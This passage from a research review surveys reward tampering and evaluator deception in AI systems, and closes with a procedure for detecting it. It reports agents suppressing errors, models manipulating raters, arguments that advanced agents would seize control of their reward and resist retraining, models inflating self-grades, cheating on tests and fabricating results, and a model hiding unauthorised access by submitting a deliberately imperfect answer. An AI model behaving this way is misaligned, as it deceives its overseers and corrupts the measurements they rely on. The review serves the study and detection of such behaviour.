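Their main example is another software installation, illustrated here with made-up numbers. The installation works half the time and is then worth 6. A failure is worth −4 if the log shows the error and −6 if the agent suppresses the message, because nobody knows to fix it. Suppressing errors therefore lowers the true expected value from 1 to 0. An evaluator who sees an empty log thinks that the agent hid a failure with probability h, and otherwise that it never tried, which is worth 0. On average, she values suppression at 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6h) = 3 − 3h. This is more than the 1 she assigns to leaving errors visible whenever h is below two-thirds, so training will teach the agent to hide its errors unless she is at least that sure that an empty log means a hidden failure.

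If the evaluator knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly, J_obs, the return she believes the agent achieves, would equal J, the true return. Designers who know only how she forms her beliefs can correct for them when interpreting her feedback, but may still be unable to infer everything she values. For example, a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the agent was suppressing errors, so designers can't use her comparisons to work out a separate value for each case. In four tests with a simulated evaluator, standard training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three to luck, because the feedback didn't determine which policy was best.

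Experiments soon found related behaviour in language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that training on an imperfect measure of human approval taught models to persuade evaluators even when the models were wrong. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and Carroll trained models on simulated user ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved appropriately with everyone else.

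Several later proposals try to correct the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator thinks happened. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand hovered in front of a ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Lang and Forré's method would count their approval in favour of grasping, not hovering. *RLHS* (2025) shows evaluators simulated later outcomes of a system's advice before they rate it, and this made the advice more useful to people.

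A third approach adds an observer whose view the agent cannot restrict. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train a monitor that reads the agent's full record and reports deception. A separate verifier checks these reports and penalises the agent for the ones it confirms. They prove that the agent will behave honestly if the verifier's errors are small enough and the penalties exceed what the agent could gain by exploiting the evaluator's limited view.

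### Knowing the policy of an agent with other goals

Knowing the policy is less of a safeguard when the agent has goals of its own. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) consider an AI system that sees a string of zeros and ones and sends a human a signal about it. The human wants to guess each digit correctly, but the system wants her to guess "1" as often as possible. They prove that if the system signals in the way that best serves its own goal, her score is at most 1.5 times what she would get with no signal. Uncertainty about the system's goals creates another problem. In *Friend or Foe* (2025), an adversarial system can always describe useful evidence as uninformative, so its user acts as if the evidence did not exist.

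Competition can restore some of the lost information. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) studies several AI systems whose goals differ from one another and from the human's. If her utility function is a weighted average of theirs, and a perfectly aligned system could have led her to her best action, she learns that action in every equilibrium of the game between the systems' designers. The weighted-average condition is demanding, because a bias shared by all the systems would put her goals outside the range of theirs.

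## Testing whether trained systems corrupt their own measurements

Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker is a planner whose designers choose its utility function directly. Most AI systems today are neural networks, and training shapes them without installing a utility function. Rewarding a network for "safe" readings may produce a system that aims at high scores, one that aims at safe valves, or a set of habits with no single aim. Only the first has the planner's reason to tape the lens.

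### Why an advanced agent might take control of its reward

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns its goal from rewards would try to control its rewards. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument using a magic box that shows how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and gives it to the agent as its reward.

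Two models then fit everything the agent has experienced. The reward is the number on the box in the "distal" model and the number the camera records in the "proximal" model. The agent can test which is correct by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent then does best by controlling what the camera records and preventing anyone from interfering.

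The argument needs six assumptions:

- The agent forms hypotheses about its environment, including the source of its reward, at least as well as a person would.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it runs an experiment when the information is worth it.
- It does not start with a large bias against the proximal model.
- It can test the two models cheaply.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, such as taking control of the reward, an agent with enough kinds of action can probably manage it.
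- A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent earns 0.5 per step honestly, could earn 1 per step by controlling the camera, and loses one step's reward by running the test. If it gives the proximal model a probability of 1%, the test is worthwhile when 0.01 × 0.5 × n exceeds 0.5, where n is the number of steps remaining, so the agent needs more than 100 steps. If the probability is one in a billion, it needs more than a billion. Cohen thinks a chess program would be in that position, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. A short horizon also protects the camera, because the agent has too few steps left for the expected gain to exceed the reward lost by testing. Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sighted agents, imitation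 and risk aversion among possible remedies, but have concerns about each.

Telling the agent which rewards to ignore may not help. If the designers press a button to cancel any reward it gets from the paper, the proximal model needs only a small change, to "the number the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button".

### Why reward might not become the goal

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, cite Alex Turner for the point that a model can consistently earn reward without representing reward at all. Turner's argument starts from what reward does during training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training program changes the network's weights θ after each action by

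Δθ = α · (r − b) · ∇ log π(a|h)

Here π(a|h) is the probability that the network takes action a after history h, and ∇ log π(a|h) is the direction of change in the weights that would make a more likely. The reward r, minus a recent average b, sets how far the weights move in that direction, and α is a constant. The network may never receive r as an input. If it repairs a valve because it detected a leak, reward strengthens the connection between leaks and repairs. Reward strengthens reasoning about reward only if such reasoning helped produce the action.

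The rule also cannot strengthen an action that the network never tries. If the network has a 0.1% chance of taping the lens in each round, it has about a 39% chance of taping it at least once in 500 rounds and a 99% chance in 5,000. By then it may have acquired other aims. A system that already aims for safe valves, and judges changes to itself by that aim, would have a reason to avoid anything that would retrain it to care about readings.

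Language models are a harder case for this argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. If a model already reasons about what a grader wants, reward can strengthen that reasoning. Cohen argues that some tasks require such reasoning. An agent that gets 50 tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games must quickly work out what earns reward in each one, so agents that investigate where reward comes from do better.

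Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking does not follow from the definition of reinforcement learning, but it leaves open the possibility that training could produce it. Cohen and colleagues describe what a capable planner would do if training made it seek reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In ordinary training, a system that aims at reward and one that aims at the task behave alike, because doing the task earns the reward. To tell them apart, a tester has to separate the reward from the task. For example, the valve agent could choose between repairing a valve for no points and collecting points while the valve stays broken. The tester should repeat this in unfamiliar settings, since a habit learned in training can look like a goal. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also distinguishes motives, such as seeking reward, from rote patterns, such as writing in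 the expected answer to a faulty test.

A language model may also recognise such a choice as a test. Højmark and colleagues give an example of a model that said it should side with users because graders would reward that. They therefore change the model's beliefs by further training instead of putting the conflict in the prompt. They train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that prefers a behaviour f and developers who prefer the opposite. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The result is

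gap = R(grader prefers f, developers oppose it) − R(developers prefer f, grader opposes it)

where R is how often the model does f. The gap is positive if the model sides with the grader and negative if it sides with the developers.

The researchers tested the method on three models they had trained, one to please a grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in nearly every comparison, but the user-pleasing model leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

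They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then has to break the promise to finish the job:

| Version of the model | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks its promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
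| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. It became far more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but the opposite belief changed little. The gap also grew in models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. On a question of coding style, the gap averaged 33 percentage points for the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version trained to cheat. For another model, Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

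These results are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's behaviour depend on what it thinks its grader wants. But satisfying a grader is different from taking control of one, and the method does not distinguish models that value approval for its own sake from models that seek it for some other purpose. The results therefore give more support to Cohen and colleagues' premise that agents will model the source of reward than to their conclusion that agents will seize it.

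### Letting models set their own grades

In November 2025, *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* reported an experiment that gave models direct control of a score. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, judged whether film reviews were positive, did single-digit arithmetic and wrote one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each training run lasted 500 rounds, under one of three conditions:

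| Condition | Does the model grade its own answer? | What determines the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No | An external score |
| Honest | Yes | An external score |
| Selfgrade | Yes | The model's own grade |

Grade inflation is the average self-assigned grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, it was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and 0.55 when it did not. For film reviews, it was about 0.20 when the grade set the reward and roughly zero or negative when it did not. When Llama graded its own summaries for reward, its reward rose to about 0.95, but its accuracy was 0.05, compared with an accuracy of 0.20 in the control condition. Mistral got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and inflate its grades at the same time.

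Decoupling grades from reward thus lowered inflation in summaries by about 0.37. The study attributes the remaining 0.55 to overconfidence, but this may overstate how overconfident the model was. The study measured accuracy with ROUGE, which counts the wording a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score low. Inflation is also hard to compare between tasks because it cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy. A model that classifies 80% of reviews correctly, for example, can have inflation of at most 0.20.

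The experiment shows that training will inflate a score that the model controls, but not that the models sought reward. The grade is one of the model's outputs, so the update rule directly reinforces high grades, even in a model with no concept of reward. According to the study, more capable models might also inflate their grades when reward does not depend on them, for example to influence whether developers deploy them.

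### Putting the reward inside the simulated world

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) had earlier made tampering measurable in a simulated room where an agent collects apples. The agent's feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or carry like any other object. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) explains that moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every later one. The researchers record the true score separately and measure corruption as the difference between the value written to the blocks and the value the agent reads from them.

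How much the agents tampered with their readings depended on the type of feedback they received. An agent trained on rewards went straight to the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. An agent trained to imitate demonstrations collected apples and left the blocks alone. A third agent received advice on the value of each action and maximised that value one step at a time. It mostly collected apples, but picked up a block whenever one was close enough to raise its reading immediately.

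Kumar and colleagues say they have no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in working order. For example, an agent might knock one over while exploring. They recommend considering corruption and true performance together, and comparing both with a baseline agent's.

### Reports from 2026

Tests of commercial models now face the same problem. In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, on software tasks. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies the task disallowed. It detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

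GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating made it hard to say how capable the model was. METR usually measures capability by how long a task would take a human if the model completes such tasks half the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives estimates from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, METR gets the low estimate by counting cheating attempts as failures. Counting them as successes puts the estimate above the range in which METR considers its test reliable.

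OpenAI's report on the model, as quoted by R&D World, acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported this behaviour. But according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that the model mentioned far less often than its predecessor that it was being tested. The model may have noticed tests less often, or noticed them without saying so.

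Højmark and colleagues collect similar reports from Anthropic. One model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately imperfect solution to avoid suspicion. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including cases where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This result is better evidence than a model's remarks about reward, because it shows that the representation affected what the model did.

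### Corrupted scores and badly chosen ones

METR's definition of cheating covers more than corrupted measurements. It can also include exploiting a badly designed score, as the robot that drove in circles did. A tester can measure how much each problem contributes with three scores: the one reported, the one the original measure gives when nobody can interfere with it, and the true quality of the work. Then

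reported − true = (reported − protected) + (protected − true)

The part in the first brackets is corruption, and the part in the second is the error of a measure that is working as designed. Suppose a system has to write a program that passes a set of tests:

| What the system does | Reported score | Original tests, run on a protected copy | Fresh tests of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a program that works | 100% | 100% | 100% |
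| Stores the expected answers to the tests | 100% | 100% | 20% |
| Changes the tests so that they always pass | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating consisted of finding out about hidden tests. A protected copy of those tests would still give it a high score, so only new tests would reveal the problem. The detected cheating rate therefore includes cases where the model did not tamper with its score.

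### How to run the test

REALab, the self-grading experiment and the work on graders each supply part of a procedure for testing whether a system corrupts its measurements.

1. **Keep a measure that the system cannot affect.** For software, this can be a sealed copy of the tests. For human feedback, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the preferences the user had before any manipulation, so a tester could record these in advance. Independent checks can be expensive. In one of their examples, a trading firm could verify its reported profits only by selling its assets, so it might check a random sample. The protected measure must also stay out of training. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) found that penalties stopped the cheating that a monitor detected, but the models still learned the cheating it missed.

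2. **Compare the protected measure with the one the system can affect.** A gap between them shows that something has gone wrong, but not why. The fault may be an accident, a badly calibrated instrument or ordinary overconfidence.

3. **Vary the system's access, and whether the score matters.** Suppose the reported score exceeds the protected one by 0.02 when the scoring program is locked and by 0.35 when the system can edit it. Access then accounts for 0.33 of the gap. If the gap shrinks again when the score no longer determines reward during training, the incentive is part of the cause, as it was for the self-graded summaries.

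4. **Check whether the system represents the change.** After the valve agent has taped the lens, the tester can give it a separate decision that depends on the valve's real condition. If it still avoids opening faulty valves, it knows that the picture is false. If it opens them, it has misled itself too. To learn whether it taped the lens for the sake of the score, the tester can change its belief about which camera produces the score and see whether the tape moves to the other one.

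If a system tampers in none of 300 independent trials, the tester can be 95% confident that it tampers in fewer than about 1% of such trials. A system that handles a million tasks could still tamper thousands of times. Applying this limit outside the test also assumes that the system behaves the same way there, which is doubtful for a model that can tell when it is being tested.
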